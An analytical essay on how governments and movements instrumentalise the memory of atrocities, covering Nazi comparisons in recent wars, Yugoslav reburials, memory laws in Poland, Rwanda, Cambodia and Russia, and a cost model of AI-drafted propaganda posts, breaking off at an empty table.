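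Putin easily meets the first two conditions, because he wanted support for an annexation and then for an invasion that was starting as he spoke. The third is harder to judge. Russian governments had cultivated the memory of 1945 and denounced Bandera's admirers well before 2014, so the war cannot explain either habit. With the war, however, a charge against a nationalist movement became a charge against the Ukrainian state. This distorted the historical record. In September 2023 Putin blamed local nationalists and antisemites for killing 1.5 million Jews in Ukraine, which shifts responsibility for a German programme of murder onto its helpers. He may believe this, which would weaken the evidence that he made the claim for political gain but would not make it more accurate. The war has also killed some of the people whose suffering he invokes, including Boris Romanchenko, a survivor of Buchenwald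 and three other Nazi camps, who died in March 2022 when Russian fire hit his block of flats in Kharkiv.

Zelensky has used the same technique. Addressing Israel's parliament by video on 20 March 2022, he likened Russia's aims to the Nazis' "final solution" and asked for weapons. He said that Ukrainians had saved Jews but did not mention those who had helped to kill them. Yoaz Hendel, an Israeli minister, called the comparison outrageous and noted that the genocide had also taken place on Ukrainian soil. Zelensky had a far better case for his demand, since his country was under attack, but he too sacrificed accuracy to support it.

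Putin has kept up the theme since. In his speech at the parade for the eightieth anniversary of victory, on 9 May 2025, he described Russia as a barrier against Nazism and said that the whole country supported its soldiers in Ukraine. An American peace plan that leaked that November included a clause prohibiting Nazi ideology. *Борба против новог нацизма завршиће се победом Русије* (Sputnik Србија, 2026) reports that Russia's ambassador to Washington promised victory over a "new incarnation of Nazism in Europe" in June 2026, at a "Candle of Memory" event held around the anniversary of the German invasion. *Путин счел правильным признать победу над неонацизмом и русофобией* (Колотилин, 2026) reports that Putin said on 19 November that it would be right to record a victory over neo-Nazism, xenophobia and Russophobia.

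### Bones and borders in Yugoslavia

Nationalists in Yugoslavia could make political use of victims' physical remains. Between 1941 and 1945 the Independent State of Croatia, a Nazi client state ruled by the fascist Ustasha movement, murdered more than 300,000 Serbs, along with most of the Jews and Roma on its territory. The killers threw many rural victims into limestone pits. After the war Josip Broz Tito's communist government commemorated the dead as "victims of fascism", said little about who had killed whom, and sealed some of the pits with concrete. Tito's Partisans had also killed tens of thousands of captured soldiers and civilians in 1945, and nobody could mourn them in public.

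In *Unmaking Multi-Ethnicity in Yugoslavia*, the American anthropologist Bette Denich recounts what she saw on visits between 1987 and 1990. Serbs made up about a tenth of the population of Kosovo, a province of Serbia, and complained of harassment by the Albanian majority. Serbia's communist party controlled the republic's media, which began to call the emigration of Serbs from Kosovo "genocide" and even applied the word to the disappearance of Serbian cultural traces. This linked a quarrel over policing and courts to the massacres of Serbs in 1941, and it alarmed Serbs in Croatia and Bosnia who had no connection with Kosovo. Slobodan Milošević built his career on the issue. In 1987 he told a crowd of Kosovo Serbs that no one had the right to beat them, and within months he led the Serbian party. On 28 June 1989, at a mass rally marking the 600th anniversary of the Battle of Kosovo, he said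 that armed battles could not yet be ruled out.

In 1990 and 1991, Serbian families and Orthodox clergy exhumed bones from pits in Herzegovina, in southern Bosnia. Ustasha men had thrown hundreds of women and children from the village of Prebilovci into one of these pits in August 1941. In August 1991 the church buried their bones, with those from other pits, in a crypt in the village. War had already broken out in Croatia, and it reached Bosnia eight months later. Croatian forces destroyed the crypt in 1992.

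In 1990 Croats also opened a pit, at Jazovka near Zagreb, where Partisans had dumped the bodies of opponents. A 1989 book by Franjo Tuđman, who became Croatia's president in 1990, put the number of dead at Jasenovac, the largest Ustasha camp, at 30,000 to 40,000. Serbian publications claimed 700,000 or more. Historians now estimate between about 77,000 and 99,000, so both sides distorted the record in the run-up to war.

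In *Dismembering Yugoslavia* (1994), Denich calls the neglected burial sites a "reservoir of traumatic memory" that nationalists on every side could manipulate. The anthropologist Katherine Verdery argues in *The Political Lives of Dead Bodies* (1999) that bones are useful in politics because they are concrete, and so seem to prove whatever the speaker says about them, and because the dead cannot object. People also feel that they owe their kin a proper burial, and a grave ties a family to a piece of land. A saying usually attributed to the Serbian politician Vuk Drašković, that Serbia is wherever there are Serbian graves, turned that tie into a territorial claim. Devic, in *Waking the Dead Who May Never Die*, argues that nationalist stories also divided the memory of earlier wars by ethnicity, with Serbs as the victims and Croats, Muslims and Albanians as the perpetrators.

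The definition fits only some features of the reburials. Families had waited fifty years to bury their dead, and they would have opened the pits as soon as the communist taboo lapsed, whoever was in power. For them the ceremonies repaired a real wrong. Verdery warns against treating reburial as mere manipulation, because for many participants it restored a proper relation between the living and their ancestors. The mobilisers added the claim that the Croats of 1991 were the Ustasha of 1941, and the demand that Serbs arm themselves or redraw borders. That claim meets all three conditions of the definition. Tuđman's party gave the claim some credibility by reviving features of the wartime state that frightened the Serbian minority, as Denich saw in Zagreb.

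Nobody has measured how much the bones contributed to the war. Denich relied on conversations and on what she saw in the media, and she also blames the economic crisis and a constitution that left minorities without redress. Her account shows how quickly people's expectations could prove wrong. A friend in Belgrade, a Partisan veteran, had assured her that Serbs would never again want the Chetniks, the royalist fighters who had cut throats all over Serbia. A few months later, young admirers of the Chetniks were selling magazines in the city centre. But explaining Serbian violence by Serbian fear carries a risk. Cushman (2004), in *Anthropology and Genocide in the Balkans*, accused some anthropologists of passing off the perpetrators' nationalist themes as neutral social science.

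### The Holocaust after 7 October 2023

Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, most of them civilians. L'Orient Today reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called it the worst attack on Jews since the Holocaust, which is accurate by the number of Jews killed in one day. By the end of the month Israel's response had killed more than 8,000 people in Gaza, according to the territory's health ministry.

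On 30 October Gilad Erdan, Israel's ambassador to the United Nations, addressed the Security Council, which had not adopted any resolution on the war. According to Al-Monitor (2023), he attached to his suit a yellow star with the words "Never Again" and said that he and his staff would wear it "until you wake up and condemn the atrocities of Hamas". The Nazis had forced Jews to wear such stars. Ynetnews' *Israeli UN envoy wears Nazi-era yellow star at UN Security Council meeting* reports that in the same speech he called Iran's rulers "today's Nazis", described their supreme leader as the führer and counted Hamas as part of their army.

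Dani Dayan, the chairman of Yad Vashem, Israel's official Holocaust memorial, immediately objected to Erdan's wearing the yellow star. In a post quoted in DW's *Israel UN envoy draws criticism for donning yellow star* (2023), he wrote that it belittled both the victims and the state. He argued that the star stood for Jewish helplessness, whereas Israel now had a strong army and decided its own fate, and he proposed wearing the Israeli flag instead. Erdan said he wore the star with pride, as a reminder that Jews had sworn to defend themselves, according to Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Israel ambassador wears yellow Star of David, saying ‘Never again is now’*.

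Erdan wanted a prompt condemnation from the Council and promised to take the star off once he got it, so his wearing it was tied to that political aim. The dispute is over whether this harmed the victims. He said nothing false about the Holocaust, and he invoked his own grandparents. But if Dayan is right, Erdan did harm them by turning the mark of people whom no state protected into a diplomat's protest badge.

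Historians disagreed over comparisons between Hamas and the Nazis. In an open letter in *The New York Review of Books* in November 2023, Omer Bartov, Christopher Browning and other scholars criticised leaders who made the comparison, arguing that it obscured the causes of the violence. Jeffrey Herf, Norman Goda and others replied that Hamas's ideology has documented links to Nazi-era antisemitism, and that historians may fairly point them out.

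Critics of Israel also invoked the Holocaust against it. In December 2023 Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked how Netanyahu differed from Hitler. In February 2024 Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said that events in Gaza had no parallel in history except Hitler's decision to kill the Jews. Israel's foreign minister summoned the Brazilian ambassador to Yad Vashem for a public reprimand. Lula replied that he had never used the word "Holocaust" and was condemning the killing of women and children. In *The New Yorker*, the journalist Masha Gessen compared Gaza to a Jewish ghetto in Nazi-occupied Eastern Europe. Gessen defended the comparison by arguing that "never again" is an empty promise if nobody may compare the present with the past.

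Israeli officials regard these comparisons as antisemitic, and IHRA's working definition of antisemitism lists comparing Israeli policy to Nazi policy as a possible example. People who make them can answer that the charge of genocide has serious support, since a UN commission of inquiry upheld it in September 2025, though Israel rejects the finding. But the commission applied the Genocide Convention, under which a genocide need not resemble the Holocaust. Lula misstated history whatever one thinks of Gaza, because he passed over Rwanda, Cambodia and the Armenians. It is less clear what he stood to gain, beyond pressure for a ceasefire. Erdoğan fits the definition of instrumentalisation better. When he spoke, local elections were three months away and an Islamist rival was attacking his government for trading with Israel. He also leads a state that denies the Armenian genocide. Gessen sought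 no office and spoke for no party, so the definition does not apply, though the analogy may still be bad.

The quarrel has also affected who speaks at commemorations. The Buchenwald memorial invited Omri Boehm, an Israeli-German philosopher and the grandson of a Holocaust survivor, to speak at the eightieth anniversary of the camp's liberation in April 2025. Israel's embassy in Berlin accused him of relativising the Holocaust. The memorial's director postponed the speech, complaining of the pressure and saying that he wanted to keep survivors out of the conflict. *Haunted Pasts and the Politics of Grief*, an essay on memory after Gaza, treats such accusations as themselves a form of instrumentalisation, used to silence opposition to Israeli violence. The embassy said it was protecting the victims' memory. Whether its accusation was instrumentalisation depends on whether it acted for the victims'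 sake or for its government's, which outsiders can hardly establish.

### Memory as a security matter

Short-term gain may explain why a leader makes such a comparison, but not why so many people accept it or why other governments react so strongly. Maria Mälksoo (2015), in *‘Memory Must Be Defended’*, offers an explanation from international relations. Governments try to protect their country's sense of identity as well as its territory and population, and scholars call the security of that identity ontological security. A story about the past is central to it. Mälksoo uses "mnemonical security" for the idea that a state must fix a particular understanding of the past in public memory to keep a stable sense of itself, which makes anyone who contradicts that understanding look like an attacker.

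She calls what follows securitisation. A speaker presents something as a threat to the community's existence, an important audience agrees, and the government takes measures it could not otherwise justify. In disputes over memory, these measures are usually laws against the rival account, but they can go further. In April 2007 Estonia moved the Bronze Soldier, a Soviet war monument, from the centre of Tallinn to a military cemetery. Russia officially remembered the Soviet army's arrival as liberation from the Nazis, while Estonia remembered it as occupation. Young Russian speakers rioted, and Dmitri Rogozhin, a member of the Russian parliament, suggested that the move could have been grounds for war.

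Mälksoo's main claim is that such defences are self-defeating, because when one government protects its memory of the past, its neighbour feels less secure and responds in kind. East European governments asked Europe to condemn communist crimes as it had condemned Nazi ones. Russia responded with a commission against the "falsification" of history and later a criminal law, which alarmed its neighbours. Denich found the same spiral between the Yugoslav republics, where each side presented itself as the victim and took the other's reaction as proof of the threat. In later work, Mälksoo calls governing through memory laws "militant memocracy" and argues that it increases the anxiety it is meant to reduce.

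This complicates the definition of instrumentalisation. A government that genuinely fears for its country's identity is pursuing a long-term aim, and some of what looks like opportunism may be fear. Mälksoo herself warns that talk of a state's "needs" can hide the strategic calculations of the people who claim to defend its memory. Her theory is therefore better at explaining why audiences are receptive than at identifying a particular speaker's motives.

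Mälksoo's remedy is to stop treating memory as a security problem and return it to ordinary politics, where people can argue fiercely without regarding each other as enemies. Neringa Klumbytė, a contributor to a recent book on Mälksoo's idea, calls this "utopian". Reviewing the book in *Defending Memory in Global Politics*, Sangar (2025) attributes such pessimism to the threat from Russia under which several contributors wrote. He points to places such as Brazil, where the Mothers of Acari won public recognition for their memories without anyone treating the matter as one of national survival. But as he acknowledges, those cases involve no rivalry between great powers, so they offer little guidance to Estonia. Mälksoo has also become less hopeful. In 2025, she and her co-authors (Belavusau et al.) wrote that a Ukrainian defeat in any form would bring more militant memory laws, and that they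 could not imagine a reconciliation in the foreseeable future.

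## Deciding by law and institution which victims are remembered

A speaker who compares an enemy to the Nazis has to persuade an audience, which may forget the comparison within a week. Laws, public holidays, museums, textbooks and archives take longer to influence what people remember, but their influence continues after the politician who set them up has left office.

Memory laws, official days, museums, textbooks and archives all affect which victims and perpetrators are remembered. Memory laws forbid people to belittle certain victims and, in some countries, to mention the guilt of certain perpetrators. The choice of an official day sets where the story starts. Cambodia's ruling party celebrates 7 January, when Vietnamese troops took Phnom Penh from the Khmer Rouge in 1979, as Victory Day, while the opposition calls it the start of a ten-year occupation. Museum curators choose which years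 to cover, and so do the writers of textbooks that pupils have to read. Since September 2023, Russian pupils in their last two years of school have used a history textbook co-written by Vladimir Medinsky, an aide to Putin, which ends with a defence of the invasion of Ukraine. Whoever controls the archives decides which of these accounts people can check. In Poland, the Institute of National Remembrance keeps the files of the communist secret police, employs its own prosecutors and produces teaching materials, and parliament chooses its head.

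### Four kinds of actor

The political scientists Michael Bernhard and Jan Kubik classify the people who use these instruments. For a 2014 book, they and their contributors studied how governments and parties in seventeen post-communist countries marked the twentieth anniversary of the fall of communism. "Mnemonic warriors" insist that only one account of the past is true and want to get rid of the others. "Pluralists" accept that several accounts have a place. "Abnegators" avoid the subject because it doesn't interest them or they might be blamed. "Prospectives" look only to the future, which they expect to solve the problems of the past as well.

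Bernhard and Kubik classify each country's "memory regime" by its mix of actors. A regime is fractured if it has at least one warrior and unified if it has only abnegators. If it has pluralists but no warriors, it is pillarised, meaning that rival memories exist side by side. They counted nine fractured countries, seven unified ones and one pillarised one, the Czech Republic.

Židek and González-Enríquez (2016), in a review of *Twenty Years after Communism*, doubt the value of the "prospective" category because the book contains no example of it. They also object that the book classifies most of the former Yugoslavia as unified only because 1989 meant little there, although the Second World War and the wars of the 1990s bitterly divided the same countries. Śledź (2017), in a review essay also titled *Twenty Years After Communism*, suspects that the argument is circular, since if a regime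 counts as fractured because it has a warrior, every fractured regime will have one by definition.

The labels are still useful if they describe how an actor treats one event rather than the actor as a whole. Rwanda's government, for example, is a warrior about the 1994 genocide but an abnegator about what its own soldiers did that year. But the labels can't be used to identify instrumentalisation. A survivor who refuses to debate whether the gas chambers existed is a warrior by this definition, and an abnegator's silence may serve a government as well as a lie would. Bernhard and Kubik also left out undemocratic states such as Russia, where a warrior can outlaw rivals instead of arguing with them.

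### Borrowed images, and an archangel in Budapest

Political actors who want recognition for one group's suffering often borrow the imagery of the Holocaust because audiences recognise it at once. In *The Appropriation of Holocaust Memory in Post-Communist Eastern Europe*, Subotić (2020) calls this memory appropriation, which means using the memory of the Holocaust to commemorate a different kind of suffering, such as life under communism or violence by another ethnic group. She traces it to the years when East European states were applying to join the European Union. The EU expected candidates to commemorate the Holocaust, but many of these countries had built their identity on suffering under Soviet rule, and an honest account of the Holocaust would have raised the subject of locals who helped the perpetrators. Governments therefore used Western forms of Holocaust remembrance to commemorate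 other victims.

In 2014 the Historical Museum of Serbia illustrated a communist prison camp on the island of Goli Otok with a famous photograph of prisoners at Buchenwald, Elie Wiesel among them. After historians protested, somebody taped up a note that wrongly identified the camp in the picture as Dachau. The Museum of Genocide Victims in Vilnius dealt with Soviet crimes, in a country where the Germans and their local helpers had murdered about 95 per cent of the Jews. It changed its name in 2018, largely under foreign pressure. In Warsaw a Polish group put up a plaque in 2017 for the 200,000 Poles supposedly murdered in a German camp. About 20,000 people had died there, most of them Jews. Subotić suspects that the invented figure was chosen because, added to the roughly 200,000 Poles killed in the Warsaw Uprising, it equals the usual estimate for the Jews imprisoned in the ghetto.

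Her evidence comes from four years of research in archives, museums and memorials, which she describes in *History, Memory, and Politics in Post-Communist Eastern Europe*, an essay for the Canadian research centre CIPS. Populist parties may have reshaped memory to win votes or drawn on existing resentments, and she concludes that each feeds the other. This makes it harder to show that an approaching election explains any particular exhibit.

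Hungary's 2011 constitution dates the loss of the country's self-determination to 19 March 1944, the day German troops marched in. On 31 December 2013, Viktor Orbán's government approved a monument in Budapest that matches this account, the Memorial to the Victims of the German Occupation. It shows an eagle, representing Germany, swooping on the Archangel Gabriel, representing Hungary. Portraying Hungary as an innocent victim leaves out its own role in the Holocaust. Hungary had been Germany's ally since 1940. Subotić writes that 60,000 Hungarian Jews died before the occupation, and that Hungarian civil servants then took an active part in deporting 430,000 more in less than two months.

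Orbán defended the monument by saying that it honoured all the victims and that there would have been no deportations without the occupation. The second claim is plausible, since Hungary had refused German requests for mass deportation in 1942 and 1943, but Hungarian authorities still organised the trains. Hungary's main Jewish federation refused state money for the anniversary year. Survivors and relatives laid out hundreds of letters, photographs and belongings in front of the site, and this counter-memorial was still there in 2025.

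The monument damaged the historical record, but the election of April 2014 does not explain well why it was built. Orbán put off construction during the campaign, resumed it two days after winning, and had the monument finished overnight in July without a ceremony, which suggests that he saw it as a political liability. The constitution points to a longer project of separating the Hungarian state from its wartime crimes, although one could argue that Orbán wanted to win voters back from Jobbik, a far-right party that took a fifth of the vote.

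### Poland and the good name of the nation

On 26 January 2018, the day before International Holocaust Remembrance Day, the lower house of the Polish parliament passed a law that made it a crime to attribute responsibility or co-responsibility for Nazi crimes to the Polish nation or state "publicly and contrary to the facts". Offenders faced up to three years in prison, even for statements made abroad. Artistic and academic work was exempt.

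The Polish government had a fair complaint. Foreign journalists and politicians, including Barack Obama in 2012, had spoken of "Polish death camps" when they meant camps that Germans built and ran in occupied Poland. Poland never had a collaborationist government, and the Germans killed around two million of its non-Jewish citizens. But Poles had burned hundreds of their Jewish neighbours alive at Jedwabne in July 1941, and others killed Jews in hiding or handed them over. The law did not specify how many Poles had to take part in a crime before a writer could connect it with the nation without legal risk. Its exemption did not cover journalists, teachers or witnesses.

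Israel and the United States protested. Within days of the law taking effect in March, the Polish League Against Defamation, a nationalist group, complained to prosecutors about an Argentine newspaper that had illustrated an article on Jedwabne with a photograph of later anti-communist partisans. On 27 June the government got a repeal of the criminal provisions through parliament in a single day. It kept the civil provisions, which let organisations sue in defence of Poland's good name, and these stayed in force after the ruling Law and Justice party lost power in 2023.

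Historians still faced pressure after the repeal. In February 2021 a Warsaw court ordered Barbara Engelking and Jan Grabowski to apologise for a passage about a wartime village head in their study of Jews in hiding. His niece had sued them under ordinary civil law, with the League's support. An appeal court overturned the ruling in August, but by then the historians had been made to defend a footnoted claim in court.

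Both the Law and Justice government and its successor in Poland have also used museums to shape remembrance. In 2017, Law and Justice replaced the director of the Museum of the Second World War in Gdańsk with Karol Nawrocki, who added displays on Polish heroism. In June 2024, managers appointed under the next government removed some of these displays, including one on a priest who died in Auschwitz, but put them back after an outcry. Nawrocki had by then become head of the Institute of National Remembrance, and Poles elected him president in 2025.

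### Rwanda and the other dead of 1994

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda's government, army and militias organised the murder of more than half a million Tutsi. The Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel army under Paul Kagame, ended the genocide by winning the war, and it has governed since. RPF soldiers also killed civilians, and in 1994 Robert Gersony, a consultant to the UN refugee agency, estimated the toll at between 25,000 and 45,000 in about five months. The UN never published his findings.

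Rwanda's national mourning begins on 7 April, and the commemoration runs for a hundred days, into July, when the country also celebrates its liberation by the RPF. One ceremony honours politicians, many of them Hutu, who died for opposing the genocide. No official ceremony commemorates the people the RPF killed.

A 2008 Rwandan law punished "genocide ideology" with ten to twenty-five years in prison, and its examples of the offence included "laughing at one's misfortune" and "stirring up ill feelings". Parliament narrowed the law in 2013 and replaced it in 2018. The current version sets a prison term of five to seven years for publicly claiming that the genocide was not planned, distorting the facts to mislead the public, or supporting the theory of a "double genocide".

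The government's defence deserves more weight here than in the other cases. Radio stations and newspapers prepared the killing of 1994, many survivors live next door to people who took part, and some of the perpetrators' sympathisers use the idea of a double genocide to argue that one crime cancels out the other. No court has found that the RPF committed genocide, and someone who says it did is at least claiming more than the evidence supports.

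Victoire Ingabire made a much smaller claim when she returned from exile in January 2010 to run for president. At the genocide memorial in Kigali, she said that Hutu victims of war crimes and crimes against humanity should be remembered too. Police arrested her that April, four months before the election, which Kagame won with 93 per cent of the vote. The Supreme Court eventually sentenced her to fifteen years in prison for conspiracy and for minimising the genocide. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled in 2017 that Rwanda had violated her freedom of expression. Kagame pardoned her the next year, but police arrested her again in June 2025 in a case against members of her party. Kizito Mihigo, a gospel singer and genocide survivor, released a song in 2014 praying for the dead on all sides. He went to prison for conspiring against the government, received a pardon, and died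 in a police cell in 2020. *In the West and online, Rwanda’s influence machine keeps churning* (Rueckert and Pfenniger, 2024) found that accounts on X have also spread accusations of genocide denial against exiles.

The government's use of the 2008 law against a presidential candidate was instrumentalisation, because the government was trying to win an election and gained at the expense of victims who already had no ceremony. Parliament may not have been instrumentalising the genocide when it passed the law fourteen years afterwards.

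### Cambodia's two denial laws

In May 2013, two months before an election, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, proposed a ban on denying the crimes of the Khmer Rouge. Kem Sokha, an opposition leader, had allegedly claimed that Vietnam staged the evidence at Tuol Sleng, the regime's most notorious prison, though he denied saying so. According to *Cambodia* (2013), a brief by the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, the authorities removed all 27 representatives of the main opposition parties from parliament on 5 June. Two days later the remaining members passed the law in a two-hour session. The government then warned Kem Sokha that he could be punished under it.

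The offence covered "any and all non-recognition, downplaying, denial or disputing" of the crimes, as well as praise for them, and carried a sentence of up to two years in prison. Cheam Yeap, a member of the ruling party, argued that denial showed contempt for the spirits of the dead and would cause their families "utmost pain". ARTICLE 19 countered that the law could frighten witnesses already nervous about testifying before the UN-backed Khmer Rouge tribunal, and researchers whose findings might contradict the approved account.

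The law that King Norodom Sihamoni signed on 1 March 2025 is harsher. People who "deny, trivialize, reject or dispute the authenticity" of the crimes face one to five years in prison and a fine of 10 to 50 million riel (about $2,500 to $12,400), according to Radio Free Asia's *Cambodia’s king approves law allowing criminal charges for Khmer Rouge denial* (2025). The law also matters to publishers and charities, because organisations can face ten times the maximum fine (Andersen, in Cambodia's *Legislative Developments Digest*, 2025). The offence covers drawings, gestures and social media posts (VietnamPlus, *Cambodia criminalises denial of Pol Pot crimes*).

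Hun Sen, who had passed the premiership to his son in 2023, asked for the new law in May 2024. His reasons are unclear. That month he had also demanded an inquiry into Vietnamese-language comments disparaging him online, some of which reminded Cambodians how many Vietnamese soldiers had died there. He had been a Khmer Rouge commander until he fled to Vietnam in 1977, and he rose to power in the government that Vietnam installed in 1979 after invading Cambodia. His party's claim to rule therefore depends partly on people seeing the invasion as a rescue. You's *Ministry Responds to Critic of Khmer Rouge Genocide Denial Ban* (2025), an article for the state news agency, reports the justice ministry's reply to critics that denial insults the dead and can retraumatise their families, and that as many as 17 European countries have similar laws.

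The government can also punish an unwelcome view of 1979 with other charges. In 2023 a court sentenced Thach Setha, an opposition politician, to three years in prison for incitement over a Facebook video about the meaning of 7 January (*Cambodian opposition figure jailed for three years*, Justice Info). The Cambodian human rights group LICADHO counted 82 arrests over speech in 2025, on subjects from the border conflict with Thailand to the murder of an opposition politician (*2025*, 2026). Because the government already had many charges to use against speech, the practical effect of the denial law is hard to isolate. The 2013 law clearly meets the definition of instrumentalisation. The case against the 2025 law is weaker because no national election is due until 2028, although the same family and party benefit from both laws.

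### Russia replaces one set of victims with another

Memorial, which Soviet dissidents founded in the late 1980s, compiled a database of more than three million victims of Soviet political repression. Russia's Supreme Court ordered Memorial to be dissolved on 28 December 2021, two months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The formal reason was that Memorial had not put the compulsory "foreign agent" label on all its material, but in court the prosecutor accused it of creating "a false image of the USSR as a terrorist state". Memorial shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2022, and many of its former members have continued its work from abroad.

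In November 2024 the Moscow authorities closed the Gulag History Museum, citing fire safety. In February 2026 the city announced that a museum about the Nazi "genocide of the Soviet people" would replace it. The fire-safety problems may have been real, but they do not explain the change of subject.

That phrase is part of a programme that began in earnest in 2020, when a court in the Novgorod region ruled that German massacres near the village of Zhestyanaya Gorka were genocide. Prosecutors have since won similar rulings in dozens of regions. Schools mark a day of remembrance on 19 April, and a federal law in force since January 2026 sets out how the state is to honour the victims and maintain their graves.

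The crimes are real, and people in the West often know little about them. German planners meant to starve tens of millions of Soviet citizens, and some three million Soviet prisoners of war died in German hands. Historians can reasonably argue that parts of this were genocidal. But the category of "Soviet people" obscures that the Germans set out to kill every Jew and did not treat Russians or Ukrainians in the same way. It also presents the Soviet state purely as a victim, while the Russian government has closed the main institutions that recorded whom that state killed. The programme is also useful now, because Putin tells Russians that they are fighting Nazis again in Ukraine. But the first court ruling came sixteen months before the full-scale invasion, so the war can explain why the programme grew, but not why it began.

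Russian criminal law protects the same version of the war. Since 2014 it has been an offence to deny facts established at Nuremberg or to spread knowingly false information about the Soviet Union's actions in the Second World War. In 2016 a court in Perm fined Vladimir Luzgin 200,000 roubles for sharing a text that said Germany and the Soviet Union had jointly attacked Poland in 1939. Both countries did invade Poland that September, under a secret agreement to divide it.

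### Narrow laws and broad ones

Survivors have good reasons to want protection from deniers, and denial is often a way of stirring up hatred against them. The UN Human Rights Committee relied on this reasoning in 1996 when it accepted that France could punish Robert Faurisson, an academic who disputed the existence of the gas chambers. In 2011 the committee wrote in General Comment 34, its guidance on free expression, that states may not impose general bans on "an erroneous opinion or an incorrect interpretation of past events". ARTICLE 19 believes that Faurisson might now win, though the committee cited his case in the comment without rejecting its earlier decision. The Camden Principles, which ARTICLE 19 helped to produce in 2009, would let states prohibit denial only where it amounts to hate speech.

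Germany's law is fairly close to that standard, because it punishes denial only when it is likely to disturb the public peace. The European Court of Human Rights has reasoned similarly. In 2015 it ruled against Switzerland for convicting Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician who had called the Armenian genocide a lie. The court ruled this way partly because his words did not amount to a call for hatred.

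| Law | What a speaker may not do | Must the speech threaten public peace or incite hatred? | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 130(3) | Approve of, deny or play down Nazi genocide | Yes | 5 years |
| Poland, March to June 2018 | Attribute Nazi crimes to the Polish nation or state, contrary to the facts | No | 3 years |
| Rwanda, 2018 | Deny the genocide, distort it, call it unplanned or support a "double genocide" theory | No | 7 years |
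| Cambodia, 2025 | Deny, trivialise, reject, dispute or glorify Khmer Rouge crimes | No | 5 years |
| Russia, article 354.1 | Deny the Nuremberg findings or spread knowingly false information about the Soviet war record | No | 5 years if online or in the media |

A broad law leaves prosecutors to decide what "distort" or "trivialise" means. Estimates of the Khmer Rouge death toll range from just over one million to more than two million. A demographer who argues for the low end may be correcting the record, as Franciszek Piper did at Auschwitz, but a Cambodian prosecutor could still call it trivialising. The drafters tried to tie the offence to the tribunal's "final judgments or ongoing proceedings", a phrase quoted in The Phnom Penh Post's *Cambodia updates Khmer Rouge denial law*. Final judgments are a sensible basis for the offence, but proceedings are not because they contain allegations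 that the judges may have rejected.

It also matters whose crimes a law covers. The historian Nikolay Koposov has argued that early bans on Holocaust denial protected the memory of a state's victims, whereas Russia's law protects the state's own memory against them. German prosecutors enforce a law about crimes Germany committed. Poland's law mostly shields the nation from accusation, Rwanda's the ruling party's story, and Russia's the state. Cambodia's law covers crimes only up to January 1979, when Hun Sen's side took over.

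Careful wording helps only where courts are independent. International IDEA's *Cambodia* (2025), a note by an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, finds that the 2025 text differs little from similar laws elsewhere, but that the ruling party has used such laws to control the history of the genocide and punish opponents. The same text would probably do less damage in Germany.

Narrow laws also have a drawback, because they leave most distortion legal. No denial law, narrow or broad, would have stopped the Budapest monument or the misleading photograph in Belgrade, because both were the work of public institutions, and governments seldom prosecute themselves. Open records are a partial remedy. According to ECCC's *The Court Report 2025* (2025), the Khmer Rouge tribunal has written a ten-module university course in Khmer, with links to its judgments and archive, for classrooms in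 early 2026. Students can use it to check what their government tells them about 1975 to 1979, though the 2025 law may deter them from openly disputing the government's account.

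## What generative tools save a political actor

Only a government can pass a memory law or replace one museum with another, but any party or movement can publish an article, a picture or a film about an atrocity. Generative tools have made all of these cheaper to produce. The fear that they will therefore make instrumentalisation more common or more effective rests on five premises:

1. Generative tools cut the cost of producing historical content.
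2. That cost had limited what political actors did.
3. The additional content, or content that better fits its audience, reaches people.
4. People who see it change their beliefs, or their support for a party, a policy or a war.
5. Museums, historians, survivors' groups and others who defend the record do not gain as much from the same tools.

The argument needs all five premises. For example, if a ministry already publishes as much as it wants, cheaper content only saves it some money. Even if all five hold, they show only that political actors will gain influence over what people believe about the past, not that any particular actor is instrumentalising an atrocity. The first two premises are about money and labour, and figures are available to test them.

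### The cost of a post

In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), Micah Musser, then a researcher at Georgetown University, modelled the costs of a propagandist who runs fake social media accounts and must keep publishing short posts on them.

When people write the posts, each one costs w/L, where w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour. Musser took both values from press reports on Russian operations. The Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company that ran fake American accounts in 2016, advertised jobs at the equivalent of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour in 2014 and 2015. Cyber Front Z, a newer operation, offered $1.41 to $2.78 in 2022. Managers expected between 5 and 25 posts an hour. These ranges imply a cost of $0.06 to $1.91 per post, with an average of about $0.44.

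Now suppose that a language model drafts the posts and a person approves or rejects each draft, perhaps after a light edit. This adds three quantities:

- α is how many times faster a person can prompt the model and review a draft than write a post. A reviewer gets through αL drafts an hour, so each review costs w/(αL).
- IC, the inference cost, is the price of generating one draft.
- p is the share of drafts that the campaign can use.

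Each draft costs w/(αL) + IC. The campaign needs 1/p drafts, on average, to get one it can use, so a usable post costs (w/(αL) + IC)/p. This is cheaper than writing by hand when

(w/(αL) + IC)/p < w/L

Multiplying both sides by p and dividing them by w/L gives

p > 1/α + IC × L/w

The last term is tiny as long as generating a draft costs far less than writing a post. Without it, the condition is p > 1/α. If a person reviews five times as fast as they write (α = 5), the tool saves money once more than one draft in five is usable.

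A draft is "usable" if it is good enough for the campaign, whether or not it is true. A museum that checks every name and date against its archive will review drafts more slowly and reject more of them, so software that saves a propagandist money can increase the museum's expenses.

Nobody had measured α for propagandists, so Musser borrowed a range of 2 to 10 from studies of programmers with AI assistants, then drew 10,000 random combinations of all the inputs. On average, the tool began to save money when 25 per cent of its drafts were usable. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 12 to 51 per cent, mostly because α is so uncertain. With 75 per cent usable, a propagandist would save about two-thirds of the cost of content, or $3 million over ten million posts, with an interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. For a highly reliable model, the saving reaches about 70 per cent.

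Even old models could reach these shares. In an experiment that Musser cites, researchers asked GPT-3, a 2020 model, for 18 articles arguing the same points as real propaganda, and 16 kept to those points.

### A worked example

If a worker earns $4 an hour and writes 10 posts an hour, each post costs $0.40. If reviewing is five times as fast as writing, the same worker can review 50 drafts an hour, at $0.08 each. Generating each draft adds one cent, so a reviewed draft costs $0.09 and the break-even share is 0.09/0.40, or about 23 per cent. The last column of the table assumes that content makes up 30 per cent of the campaign's total budget.

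| Share of drafts usable (p) | Cost of a usable post | Hours of work for 1,000 posts | Change in content cost | Change in total budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
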